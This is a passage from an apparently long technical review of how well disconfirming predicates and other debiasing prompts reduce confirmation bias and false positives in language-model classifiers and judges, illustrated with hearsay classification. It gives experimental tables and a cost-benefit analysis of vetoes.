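The pairs helped older models in the first trial and hurt newer ones in the second, but the change in models may not be the only reason. No model was tested in both trials, and the setup also changed. In 2025, Sadowski and Chudziak applied the hearsay rule with a solver from NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. In 2026, they used Pellet instead and moved the definitions that the models read into OWL files.

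Given the same answers, both reasoners should reach the same verdict on a simple "and" rule, so the change of reasoner matters only if one of them failed on some cases or treated missing answers differently. A change in the wording of the predicates could matter more. Running o1 once with the new code would have helped considerably to separate the effect of the model from that of everything else.

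The two trials also differ less on hearsay, the only task they share, than the headline results suggest. With o3-mini's misprinted score corrected, the pairs raised average F1 by 3.1 points in the first trial, or by only 0.9 if o1 is left out. In the second trial, they lowered it by 2.8 points. The changes vary so much from model to model that a difference this large between groups of six and eleven models wouldn't be unusual by chance (p is about 0.14). Most of the apparent reversal comes from the eligibility task, which the first trial didn't include.

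Some closely related models responded differently on hearsay. The pairs raised o1's F1 by 14.5 points but lowered that of o3, a later reasoning model from the same company, by 5.7. DeepSeek V3 lost 1.6 points and DeepSeek v3.2 lost 16.1. Claude Sonnet changed little, losing 1.3 points in version 3.7 and 0.8 in version 4.5. Each result comes from one run of 94 cases, where a single changed label can shift F1 by about a point, so only the larger differences deserve much attention.

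The second paper also overstates the difference between the two trials' results. It reports that o3-mini gained 13.7 points in the first trial, but that figure depends on the misprinted F1 and should be 7.0. It calls the effect in the second trial "consistently negative" across the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 models, but Claude 4.5 Haiku improved on two of its three tasks, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each improved slightly on method application.

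### What the reviewers asked for

Sadowski and Chudziak submitted the paper to the *Semantic Web* journal, where all three reviewers recommended a major revision in April and May 2026. One praised its open discussion of the changed result on paired predicates. None asked for a new test of the pairs, but several of their requests concern the evidence about the pairs.

The first reviewer wanted at least one worked example of a failure, since the authors present the inspectable record of answers as a strength of the method. This reviewer also suggested confidence intervals or tests that make fewer assumptions than the t-test. The reviewer found that the public code includes logs of the models' replies for only some of the 33 combinations, so outsiders can check only some of the predicate answers. The second reviewer couldn't tell how the software treats missing or made-up answers, which matters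 for any rule that depends on a disconfirming predicate being false.

The third reviewer pointed out that a few changed answers can shift F1 substantially in test sets this small. The reviewer also asked whether the authors knew the test cases when they wrote the definitions, and whether the open-world assumption explains why decomposition finds more positives than few-shot prompting does. That explanation seems backwards, because a rule whose conditions are all positive applies only when all of them are on record, so missing facts would lead the classifier to find fewer positives.

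Sadowski and Chudziak have since submitted a revised version, which the journal lists as under review. The new abstract describes the definitions as derived from authoritative rule sources, whereas the earlier one called them expert-authored. The new abstract also mentions an added demonstration with more than two classes and consistency checking. Neither abstract mentions the paired predicates.

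## Other ways to make a model weigh both sides

Paired predicates lowered average performance in the second trial, but they are only one way to make a model consider evidence against its answer. Psychologists developed several others for people, and researchers have since tried some of them on language models. These methods address different senses of confirmation bias and have different drawbacks.

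### From "consider the opposite" to "could you be wrong?"

In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy called "consider the opposite". Their participants read studies on whether the death penalty deters murder. People tend to find more fault with studies that contradict their views, and telling participants to be fair and unbiased did little to change this. The researchers had more success when they had participants ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study differently if its results had pointed the other way.

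*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes a later experiment in which people answered factual questions, considered how their answers might be wrong, and then answered again. Combining the two answers helped about ten times as much as simply asking for a second one. This kind of benefit is harder to get from a classifier because a yes and a no can't be averaged the way two estimates of a date can, so the designer has to choose between them.

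Hills tried a similar remedy on ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in July 2025. After the model answered a question, he asked, "Could you be wrong?" In one case, the model had to assign each of 14 words to Sara or John. It assigned all the words about home and family to Sara and all those about work to John. Its response to the follow-up question described these assignments as following gender stereotypes.

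In another case, the model answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of an invented organ, although one of the options was "I don't know or cannot answer". After the follow-up, it pointed out that the disorder appeared to be fictional. In the last case, it explained the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people struggle to choose when they have many options. It mentioned only after the follow-up that the effect is disputed. A meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero.

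Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But these demonstrations don't measure accuracy. All three cases began with a flawed answer, so a model that replied "Yes, I could be wrong" every time would have done well. A designer who wanted to use the question in a hearsay classifier would need to ask it after correct labels too, and count how many the model abandoned. The question also comes after the model has chosen a label, whereas a disconfirming predicate comes before.

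### Listing the evidence on both sides

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had models list the evidence for and against a claim before judging it. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset in which human annotators collected the evidence. A claim can be supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or "conflicting", meaning some evidence supports it and some contradicts it.

The dataset labels the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" as "conflicting" because the evidence refutes it for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. This error is closest to the form of confirmation bias in which a model discounts contrary evidence, although here the model had made no earlier decision. It differs from a bias towards answering yes because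 it can go in either direction.

The procedure has two steps:

1. The model receives the claim and the evidence and lists the items that support the claim and the items that refute it. The prompt doesn't mention the possible verdicts.
2. In a new conversation, the model receives the claim, the evidence and its own list, and chooses a verdict under the same instructions as a model that judges directly.

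Xu tested this on four models with built-in reasoning switched off or minimized. The table shows error rates on 150 conflicting claims and 100 one-sided ones, first without the list and then with it. The d′ values are estimates, calculated by counting any verdict other than "supported" or "refuted" as a hit on a conflicting claim, and a "conflicting" verdict as a false alarm on a one-sided claim.

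| Model | One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims | "Conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.293 → 0.180 | 0.090 → 0.200 | 1.9 → 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.302 → 0.221 | 0.051 → 0.082 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.483 → 0.389 | 0.040 → 0.040 | 1.8 → 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.216 → 0.250 | 0.180 → 0.130 | 1.7 → 1.8 |

The counts show a smaller reduction in error than the half Xu reports. With the list, GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 24 of its 44 one-sided verdicts but gave new ones on 7 conflicting claims that it had previously handled correctly, so the total fell by 39 percent, to 27. The total fell by 27 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 19 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Mistral Small 4 made slightly more of these errors, but the increase was small enough to be chance.

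The list mainly lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's threshold for calling any evidence conflicting. False "conflicting" verdicts more than doubled, while d′ stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet 5 shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Only gpt-oss-120b improved on conflicting claims without getting visibly worse on the others.

Even that improvement is uncertain. The listing step reduced one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims from 72 to 58 of 149. But when Xu sent the same prompts to gpt-oss-120b through a different provider, without the listing step, these verdicts also fell by 14, from 71 to 57 of 147. The experiment didn't repeat each condition to measure this kind of variation.

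Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how common conflicting evidence is. The test set had more conflicting claims than one-sided ones, but AVeriTeC's development set of 500 claims has only 38 conflicting ones and 427 one-sided ones. With that mix and the rates in the table, GPT-5.6 Terra's list would remove about 4 one-sided verdicts and add about 47 false "conflicting" ones.

The labels are also open to question. In a trial run, two reviewers independently assessed 20 claims. One judged three to be conflicting and the other judged two, with no overlap.

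### Seeing the contrary evidence and ignoring it

A model might give a one-sided verdict because it missed the contrary evidence or because it detected it but didn't act on it. To find out which, Xu asked each model in a fresh conversation whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quotation for each. Two of the four models answered reliably enough to use. GPT-5.6 Terra reported the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict in only 8 and 12 percent, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly.

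The lists show the same problem. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts after listing the evidence, and in 18 of them its own list included items pointing the other way. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 33, and its list included such items in 23. Some of those items may have been too weak to matter, but writing down contrary evidence doesn't guarantee that it will affect the verdict. Similarly, a hearsay classifier that judges IsInCourt and then chooses the label itself could choose one that doesn't reflect that judgment.

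A program can overrule a model's one-sided verdict when there is contrary evidence. Xu tested a version of this veto on a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. A separate call to Claude Haiku 4.5 split each claim into parts and checked the evidence for each part. If it found mixed evidence for any part, the program replaced a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" with "conflicting", even when that finding was wrong. One-sided verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims fell from 28 to 15, but correct verdicts on the 100 one-sided claims also fell, from 78 to 65.

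The wording of the label definitions mattered more than either procedure. The standard prompt explained in detail when to use "conflicting", told the model not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three examples. When Xu replaced this with a short description of each label, one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims rose to between 59 and 64 percent in all four models. The detailed wording prevented 23 to 57 of these errors per model, while the lists prevented at most 17.

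The paper is inconsistent about the drawbacks of the detailed wording. Its table suggests that the wording also produced 2 to 15 more false "conflicting" verdicts per 100 one-sided claims, so part of its effect was probably a change of threshold too. Still, the wording needs no extra model call, and a designer can try it before building a two-step procedure.

### Looking for counterexamples

Some remedies specifically target the habit of seeking only tests that would confirm a guess. Jhaveri and colleagues adapted two from research on people and tested them in their version of Wason's number game.

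Under Think-in-Opposites, the model picks one property of the last triple it tested and proposes a triple with the opposite property. If it has just tried 2-4-6, which goes up, it might try 6-4-2. Under Dual-Goal, the model looks for two rules at once. DAX is the hidden rule, and MED covers every triple that breaks it. The model must guess both rules, and the feedback on each triple is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no".

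According to the paper's abstract, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent, but those figures match only the six model configurations with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of games in which the model found the rule, calculated from the results for each model.

| | Plain instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six configurations with reasoning | 42 | 55 | 57 |
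| Five configurations without reasoning | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| All eleven | 32 | 41 | 37 |

Think-in-Opposites raised success in ten of the eleven configurations and left the other unchanged. Dual-Goal raised success in every configuration that used reasoning but lowered the average for those that didn't. With Dual-Goal, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41 to 60 percent with reasoning on and fell from 33 to 10 percent with it off.

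Dual-Goal is closer to paired predicates, because the model has to state both a rule and its complement. Its mixed results fit the suggestion that extra questions burden some models. However, the prompt also changed the form of the guesses and the feedback, so the additional rule may not have caused the harm.

Both prompts made the reasoning longer. Across the five reasoning configurations with token counts (tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), Think-in-Opposites raised the average number of tokens per turn by 17 percent, and Dual-Goal raised it by 38 percent.

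Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models to think in opposites without being prompted to. They recorded the triples and reasoning that each model produced under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained it to produce the same output under the plain instructions. The full set contained 72,000 examples. On new number rules, the trained models did about as well without the prompt as the untrained models did with it.

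Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. The trained models improved on the Blicket test, in which a player works out which objects switch on a machine, though prompting them directly on that task still worked better. The researchers also gave the models competition mathematics problems, with up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. The smaller model eventually solved 60 percent of the AIME 2025 problems after the training, up from 33 percent before. The larger model's score rose from 73 to 80 percent, which could be chance. In this test the researchers told the models each time they were wrong, but a classifier in use doesn't get that feedback.

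### Why choosing a test differs from judging a text

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, twelve models tried to discover a category, such as "animal", from three examples that all came from a narrower one, such as "vertebrate". The models could then propose more examples and learn whether each belonged to the broader category. GPT-5.2-Chat, the most successful model, found the category in 75 percent of games and expected only 27 percent of the examples it proposed to confirm its guess. The models without extended reasoning expected 66 to 82 percent of their examples to confirm their guesses, and they found the category in 33 to 41 percent of games.

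The benchmark compared models without changing how any of them chose tests, so other differences between them could explain part of this gap. Models that failed were also more likely to propose categories that only partly overlapped with the right one, and some guessed superficial patterns, such as all the words starting with the same letter.

A player in these games can gain new information by testing an example that doesn't fit its guess, such as three insects when the guess is "vertebrates". A hearsay classifier gets no new information from IsInCourt, because the same model answers it by reading the same text.

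Jhaveri and colleagues separate bias in choosing evidence from bias in interpreting it, and they study only the first. Their results are therefore more relevant to a system that decides which documents to open or searches to run before it labels a case. For example, a legal assistant checking for hearsay could miss the page showing that the witness was testifying if it looked only for out-of-court statements.

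Which tests are useful also depends on whether the model's guess is too narrow or too broad. Most guesses in *FALSIFYBENCH* were too narrow, so the useful tests were cases outside them. A classifier that labels cases as hearsay too readily is applying too broad a definition, so the useful test is to check the cases it has labelled as hearsay. Proposing cases that nobody would call hearsay would not reveal that error, even though it looks more like an attempt at falsification.

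### Saying what counts as an error

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) studied models that check other models' work. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in answers that another model had written from retrieved passages. A false positive here is an error reported in something correct, so a judge that reports errors too readily resembles a classifier that says yes too readily.

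Using 166 answers, the researchers varied whether the judge was given the user's question, the passages, and typed requirements, which set out what counts as a defect. They then averaged the effect of adding each one across the different orders of adding them. The typed requirements removed the most false positives, 3.59 per error-free answer, but did not help the judge find more real errors. The passages raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. Showing the question neither reduced false positives nor helped the judge find more errors.

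This suggests that a designer should tighten a predicate's definition before adding its opposite. If a model calls too much evidence hearsay because ProvesTruth is vague, defining ProvesTruth more clearly addresses the cause. But Kumar and colleagues got this result from an analysis they ran after their planned prediction, which treated the type of judge as a fourth factor, had failed. More detail also isn't always better. In another of their experiments, on whether responses followed instructions, a list of 25 types of defect raised the share of errors found by 7.7 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 19 points.

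Asking a more exact question also reduced false alarms. When asked whether a response satisfied every requirement in the instruction, rather than whether it was good, the judge wrongly faulted 41 percent of the requirements the response had met, down from 55 percent. But when another model revised the responses using these criticisms, the results were no better than with the vaguer question.

Another method took less compute. It numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported. False positives fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. A hearsay classifier could use the same idea by requiring the model to quote the words in the case that make each predicate true. Nobody has tested whether that would reduce its false positives.

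Having the judge restate the source before judging a set of summaries lowered its accuracy from 70.0 to 66.5 percent and raised false positives, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. As a control, Kumar and colleagues had the judge restate the judging instructions at a similar length, and accuracy was lower still. The added writing therefore seems to have reduced accuracy regardless of its content, so a test of disconfirming predicates needs an irrelevant predicate for comparison.

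Adding relevant material can also mislead a judge. When the researchers gave the judge a correct news summary written by a person alongside the original article, the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31 to 70 percent. A good summary leaves things out, and the judge may have treated anything missing from the reference summary as unsupported. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

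### Warnings that backfire

Some prompts warn the model that the user may be mistaken, which is meant to counter its tendency to follow the slant of a question. Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026) summarises a test of such prompts by Jeong, Kim and colleagues. The test used 1,430 medical multiple-choice questions and 294 mathematics problems, presented with a user's wrong answer, faulty reasoning, or both. The main test covered ten open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

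One of the guard prompts told the model to verify the reasoning first. Some models recovered from the user's error and others did not change, but four of the ten got worse. The results tracked reasoning ability more closely than model size. A model that can't find the flaw in an argument may become more convinced by examining it. The models adopted the user's wrong answer 78 percent of the time when it was a common mistake and 39 percent when it was less plausible.

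A warning can also help models catch false claims but make them respond worse to sound ones, which a test using only false claims would miss. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu et al., 2026) tested models on cancer patients' questions that rested on false assumptions. With automatically refined warnings, accuracy on these questions reached 80 percent. But the models also reported false assumptions in 41 percent of 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained none, and their scores on other medical tests fell by a relative 10 percent.

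*Beyond Belief* (2026) had more success with "prebunking", a warning that prepares a model for misinformation before it reads any. The test used invented notices that told the reader to act on a false policy or deadline. Llama 3.1 8B acted on the false claim in 18 of 20 trials without the warning and 13 of 20 with it, and Gemma 2 27B went from 14 to 8. Taken together, the reduction is larger than chance would easily produce. However, these figures cover only false claims, so a model that had become less likely to act on any notice, true or false, would give the same result.

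### The methods side by side

The experiments by Xu and by Kumar and colleagues are the most relevant to classifiers, because their models judged fixed texts and the researchers counted new errors as well as corrected ones. The table uses the four senses of confirmation bias where one applies.

| Method | Sense of bias addressed | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Could you be wrong?" after the answer (Hills) | No single sense; stereotypes, overconfidence and omissions | Brought out problems in three kinds of flawed answer | One more reply per text; effect on correct answers not measured |
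| List evidence for and against (Xu) | Discounting contrary evidence | One-sided verdicts fell by 19 to 39 percent in three of four models | One more call; false "conflicting" verdicts rose from 9 to 20 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Think-in-Opposites (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Seeking only confirming tests | Success rose from 32 to 41 percent across all configurations | 17 percent more tokens per turn with reasoning |
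| Dual-Goal (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Seeking only confirming tests | Success rose from 42 to 57 percent with reasoning and fell from 19 to 13 without | 38 percent more tokens per turn with reasoning |
| Typed requirements (Kumar and colleagues) | Asserting what the question names, by analogy | 3.59 fewer false positives per error-free answer | A longer prompt; no more real errors found |
| Restate the source first (Kumar and colleagues) | Asserting what the question names, by analogy | Accuracy fell from 70.0 to 66.5 percent | A longer reply and more false positives |
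| "Verify the reasoning first" (Yesil Science) | Following the slant of the question | Some models recovered | Four of ten models got worse |
| Precautionary warnings (Zhu et al.) | Following the slant of the question | Accuracy reached 80 percent on misleading questions | False assumptions "found" in 41 percent of sound questions |
| Prebunking (*Beyond Belief*) | Accepting false claims, close to following a question's slant | Models acted on false claims in 21 of 40 trials, down from 32 | A longer prompt; effect on true claims not measured |

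## What decides whether the benefit lasts in stronger models

Most remedies that removed wrong labels also removed some right ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many wrong labels the model produces, and a stronger model usually produces fewer. The tradeoff is easiest to calculate for a veto, which blocks a positive label when a disconfirming predicate is true, because a veto can only change a yes to a no.

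### The break-even condition for a veto

Suppose a share π of the texts are positive, and the classifier has recall H and false positive rate F before the veto. Out of N texts, it gives NπH correct yeses and N(1 − π)F wrong ones. Let v be the share of the wrong yeses that the veto catches, and f the share of the correct yeses that it wrongly blocks. The veto removes N(1 − π)Fv errors and adds NπHf new ones, so errors fall only if:

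(1 − π)Fv > πHf

The table works this out for an invented set of 1,000 texts, with π = 0.4, H = 0.95 and v = 0.6.

| False positive rate (F) | Correct yeses wrongly blocked (f) | False positives removed | True positives lost | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 126 | 19 | 107 fewer |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 18 | 19 | 1 more |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 18 | 4 | 14 fewer |

When F falls from 0.35 to 0.05, the veto gets no worse, but it has only 30 false positives to block instead of 210, and it could still wrongly block any of the same 380 true positives. If it wrongly blocks only 1 percent of those true positives, it again does more good than harm.

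Dividing both sides by f and by (1 − π)F gives a form that is easier to check:

v/f > πH / ((1 − π)F)

The left side of the inequality is how many times more likely the veto is to block a wrong yes than a correct one, which is 12 in the first two rows. The right side is the number of correct yeses for each wrong one. That number is 1.8 for the weaker classifier and 12.7 for the stronger one, so the same veto easily satisfies the inequality for the weaker classifier but narrowly fails it for the stronger one. Recall can't rise much above 0.95, so if v stays the same, the veto keeps helping as long as wrong vetoes become rarer about as fast as wrong yeses do.

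A veto can still help a stronger classifier when the label is rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 texts are positive, the stronger classifier gives about 48 correct yeses and 48 wrong ones. A veto with v = 0.6 and f = 0.05 then removes about 29 of the wrong yeses and about 2 of the correct ones. A balanced test set could therefore suggest that a veto has stopped helping when it would still help in use.

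### The veto can get worse at catching errors

The value of v may change in a stronger model. Such a model already gets the easy negatives right, so its remaining false positives are probably the hardest cases for it. If it misreads the mechanic's remark as offered to prove that the brakes were failing, it will probably also reject the defeater "the party offers the words only to show that the driver was warned", because both answers come from the same misreading. If v fell to 0.3 in the stronger classifier above, the veto would remove 9 false positives and would help overall only if it blocked fewer than 2.4 percent of the correct yeses.

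A veto on a bare negation such as IsInCourt takes effect only when the model contradicts itself. If a model never does, v and f are both 0, however many errors it still makes.

The same calculation applies to the two main trials, although their pairs changed the labels indirectly. In the first trial, adding the pairs to the version with a reasoner removed a net 47 percent of the false positives and 12 percent of the true positives. In the second, which used newer models, the estimated figures are about 20 percent and 12 percent. The pairs therefore removed about the same share of true positives in newer models as in older ones, but less than half as large a share of false positives.

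The pairs did harm in the second trial because they removed a smaller share of the false positives. That trial also started with more true positives per false positive, about 3.3 compared with 1.4, but this difference alone would not have made the pairs harmful. If they had still removed 47 percent of the false positives, they would have removed about 180, slightly more than the 160 or so true positives they removed. The smaller share could reflect the newer models or the two added tasks, since both changed between the trials.

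### When one kind of error costs more

The condition so far treats a false positive and a miss as equally bad. If a false positive costs A and a miss costs B, the veto pays when:

A(1 − π)Fv > BπHf

Suppose a wrong hearsay label does five times as much harm as missing real hearsay, because a lawyer who trusts the label drops good evidence. For the stronger classifier with f = 0.05, the veto removes 18 false positives but adds 19 misses, so it lowers accuracy. It is still clearly worthwhile, because removing 18 false positives prevents as much harm as avoiding 90 misses.

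The opposite can happen with a weak classifier. If a moderator considers a missed threat ten times as bad as a false alarm, the 19 lost true positives in the first row of the table count as 190 false alarms. The veto removes only 126 false alarms, so it does harm even though it reduces total errors by 107.

Calls to the model also cost money. A program can skip the disconfirming question when another predicate has already returned no, so it needs one extra call only when the others all return yes. For the weaker classifier, that means 590 extra calls to avoid 107 errors, or 5 to 6 calls per error. For the stronger one with f = 0.01, it means 410 extra calls to avoid 14 errors, or about 29 per error. The question may still be worth paying for with the stronger classifier, but the money might do more good elsewhere.

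### Are newer models less biased?

Sadowski and Chudziak suggested that the pairs may have stopped helping because confirmation bias is less common in current models. Comparisons between models only partly support this.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and their order varied. The model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both parts. In about half of the 720 trials per model, it also gave a rating after the first part. Neither the order nor the extra rating changes the evidence, so neither should affect the final rating. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with Polish legal professionals and lay people.

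| | Final rating, exonerating part last | Final rating, incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

The order of the evidence had much less effect on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-4o. The early rating also had much less effect on GPT-5.2, raising its final ratings by at most 0.33 points, compared with 0.70 and 1.27 points for GPT-4o.

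However, this isn't quite confirmation bias, which would have led the models to give more weight to the part they read first. Both gave more weight to the part they read last. The early rating did not fix GPT-4o's first impression in place either, since its final guilt rating was higher even when the exonerating part came first. The result is more useful as a warning that an extra question can shift a later answer, and that the shift may differ between models. Bessis and colleagues note that they would need a neutral intermediate question to tell whether the early judgment or the extra step itself caused the shift.

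None of the three prompts meant to reduce these effects worked in both models, and the order effect persisted under all three. An instruction to take time and reason carefully reduced the order effect by 0.32 points in GPT-4o but made no reliable difference in GPT-5.2. An instruction to be ready to justify the rating made no reliable difference in GPT-4o and increased the effect by 0.39 points in GPT-5.2.

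*DERELAB* tests confirmation bias more directly, by checking whether a model gives up a conclusion when new evidence defeats it. Its conversations are about objects with invented names. For example, a model might read that a Zibber is red and that red objects are generally cubic, conclude that the Zibber is cubic, and then learn that the Zibber is an exception. The benchmark compares accuracy after updates that support the model's current "yes" with accuracy after updates that weaken it. The table gives results for reasoning with general rules like this one.

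| Model | Right after supporting updates | Right after weakening updates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 88.1% | 87.3% |

A model's release date or general ability is a poor guide to how it handles contrary evidence. GPT-5.1 almost never revised correctly, although it is newer and far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-4-12B, a fairly small model, had a gap of only 8 points.

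The kind of reasoning also mattered a great deal. On problems about categories and subcategories, GPT-5.1 was right after 71.2 percent of weakening updates and GPT-5-mini after 99.7 percent. A fixed reluctance to revise answers would not explain why GPT-5-mini failed on the other kind of problem but almost never on this one. Some failures may also be less serious than they look. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and changing from "yes" to "unknown" when the expected answer was "no" would count as wrong. In a classifier, that change would be enough to prevent a false positive.

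Another experiment bears on where to put a disconfirming question. Normally the models gave their conclusion first and then said whether the update had strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect. When the researchers reversed the two questions for six models, the gap widened in five of them. In Qwen3-32B with thinking off, it grew from 67 to 82 points.

The models also became worse at recognising contrary evidence. Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 97 percent of the weakening updates when it answered that question second, but only 26 percent when it answered it first. For a veto, that would be a steep fall in v. The test used invented objects, so the result may not hold for hearsay, but it is a reason not to assume that the disconfirming question should come first.

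### A model that already rejects too much

A disconfirming predicate is a poor choice for a model that errs mainly by answering no. In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, Catalán Gris and Gerdes paired each of 235 claims from journal articles on syntax with a false counterpart. One true claim is that all intransitive verbs in the Australian language Warlpiri combine with an absolutive subject. The false version replaces "absolutive" with "ergative", another grammatical case. GPT-5.2 judged each claim separately, without the article.

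It rejected 92 percent of the false claims but accepted only 52 percent of the true ones, which works out to about 18 false positives and 113 misses. A veto that caught every false positive and blocked nothing else could fix only 18 of the 131 errors.

A realistic veto might add more errors than it removes. GPT-5.2 gave about 6.8 correct yeses for each wrong one, so a veto that caught 60 percent of the false positives would have to block fewer than 9 percent of the correct yeses to reduce total errors. At 12 percent, the rate at which the pairs lost correct labels in both main trials, it would remove about 11 errors and add about 15. A model that rejects nearly half of all true claims when asked directly could easily exceed that rate when asked to look for reasons to say no.

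GPT-5.2 was also in the second trial, where the pairs caused one of the largest drops on the eligibility task, which also depends on confirming that a claim is true. The comparison is loose because a classifier is given the relevant text, while GPT-5.2 was relying on what it had learned in training. Some of its rejections may also be defensible, since what counts as true in syntax can depend on the theory.

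Presenting the claims in lists of ten changed the balance of GPT-5.2's errors. The model accepted 69 percent of the true claims and rejected 81 percent of the false ones, and its accuracy rose from 72 to 75 percent. The lists made it more willing to say yes (c fell from 0.7 to 0.2), but there was no sign that it got better at telling true claims from false ones (d′ went from about 1.5 to 1.4).

Catalán Gris and Gerdes also put true claims beside their false counterparts and asked which was more accurate, which is close to the idea behind paired predicates. GPT-5.2 chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent when it judged claims one at a time, but the researchers point out that choosing between two claims is easier. Under the usual assumptions, a d′ of 1.5 should produce about 85 percent correct choices, and 80 percent implies a d′ of only 1.2. Seeing a claim next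 to its opposite apparently did not help GPT-5.2 recognise the truth.

### Do prompts still change accuracy?

If current models already classify about as well as they can, changing the prompt may only replace one kind of error with another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested this with ten reasoning models. Each model was given the reference answers and judged whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were correct. The prompts ranged from the basic instruction alone to one that added detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and many examples.

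Between the shortest prompt and the longest, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 96.0 percent, while the share of errors that were false positives fell from 81 to 52 percent. The table shows these shares as counts.

| Judge | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 330 → 249 | 76 → 226 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 → 61 | 2 → 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 → 18 | 7 → 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 → 22 | 4 → 54 |
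| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 22 | 9 → 56 |

Across the ten models, the longest prompt removed 81 false positives and added 150 misses, or nearly two misses for each false positive removed. The ratio was similar for the pairs in the second trial. The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose errors were almost all false positives, improved without adding misses. GPT-5.6 Terra had 47 more misses and no fewer false positives.

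Some of the added misses may not be real mistakes. When at least 90 percent of the combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort gave the same answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used that answer as the correct label. This determined 553 of the 600 labels. A strict judge that correctly flagged a flaw the others missed would then be marked wrong. This could exaggerate the harm from the longest prompt, though it wouldn't explain why some models became stricter and others hardly changed.

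Prompts can still raise accuracy when they contain information the model lacks. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tested four models on messages from economics experiments, using instructions that researchers had written for human annotators. One task was to grade how many steps ahead a player was thinking, using categories from a specialised theory. GPT 5.4's labels matched the annotators' on 47 percent of messages with a one-line description and on 81 percent with the full instructions, which include edge cases and rules for separating adjacent categories.

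Another task was to decide whether a message contained a promise, a concept that needs little explanation. The full instructions raised agreement only from 73 to 74 percent. Adding 21 worked examples to them raised it to 88 percent.

Much of the other advice about prompts no longer mattered for GPT 5.4. Changing the layout or wording, or giving the model an expert role, had little or no consistent effect. Çelebi and Penczynski point out that most such advice comes from research on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and argue that it helps in fewer and fewer situations. Their setting favours that conclusion, because the instructions were unusually thorough, the messages came from tightly controlled experiments, and the test included only messages on which both annotators agreed.

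This suggests separating the effect of the information in a disconfirming predicate from the effect of simply asking the question. A bare negation such as IsInCourt adds no new information, but a defeater shows the model where the category ends, and the benefit of that information could persist when the model changes. Hearsay may be more like promises than like the specialised theory, however, because a capable model has probably already learned the definition. If so, worked examples that look like hearsay but aren't might help more than another definition.

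In the same experiments, Çelebi and Penczynski lengthened the instructions by 50 to 275 percent, with relevant elaboration in one version and irrelevant text in another. Neither version significantly changed GPT 5.4's accuracy. If extra predicates do overload a model like this one, the cause is more likely to be the additional judgments than the additional text.

### Does built-in reasoning already weigh both sides?

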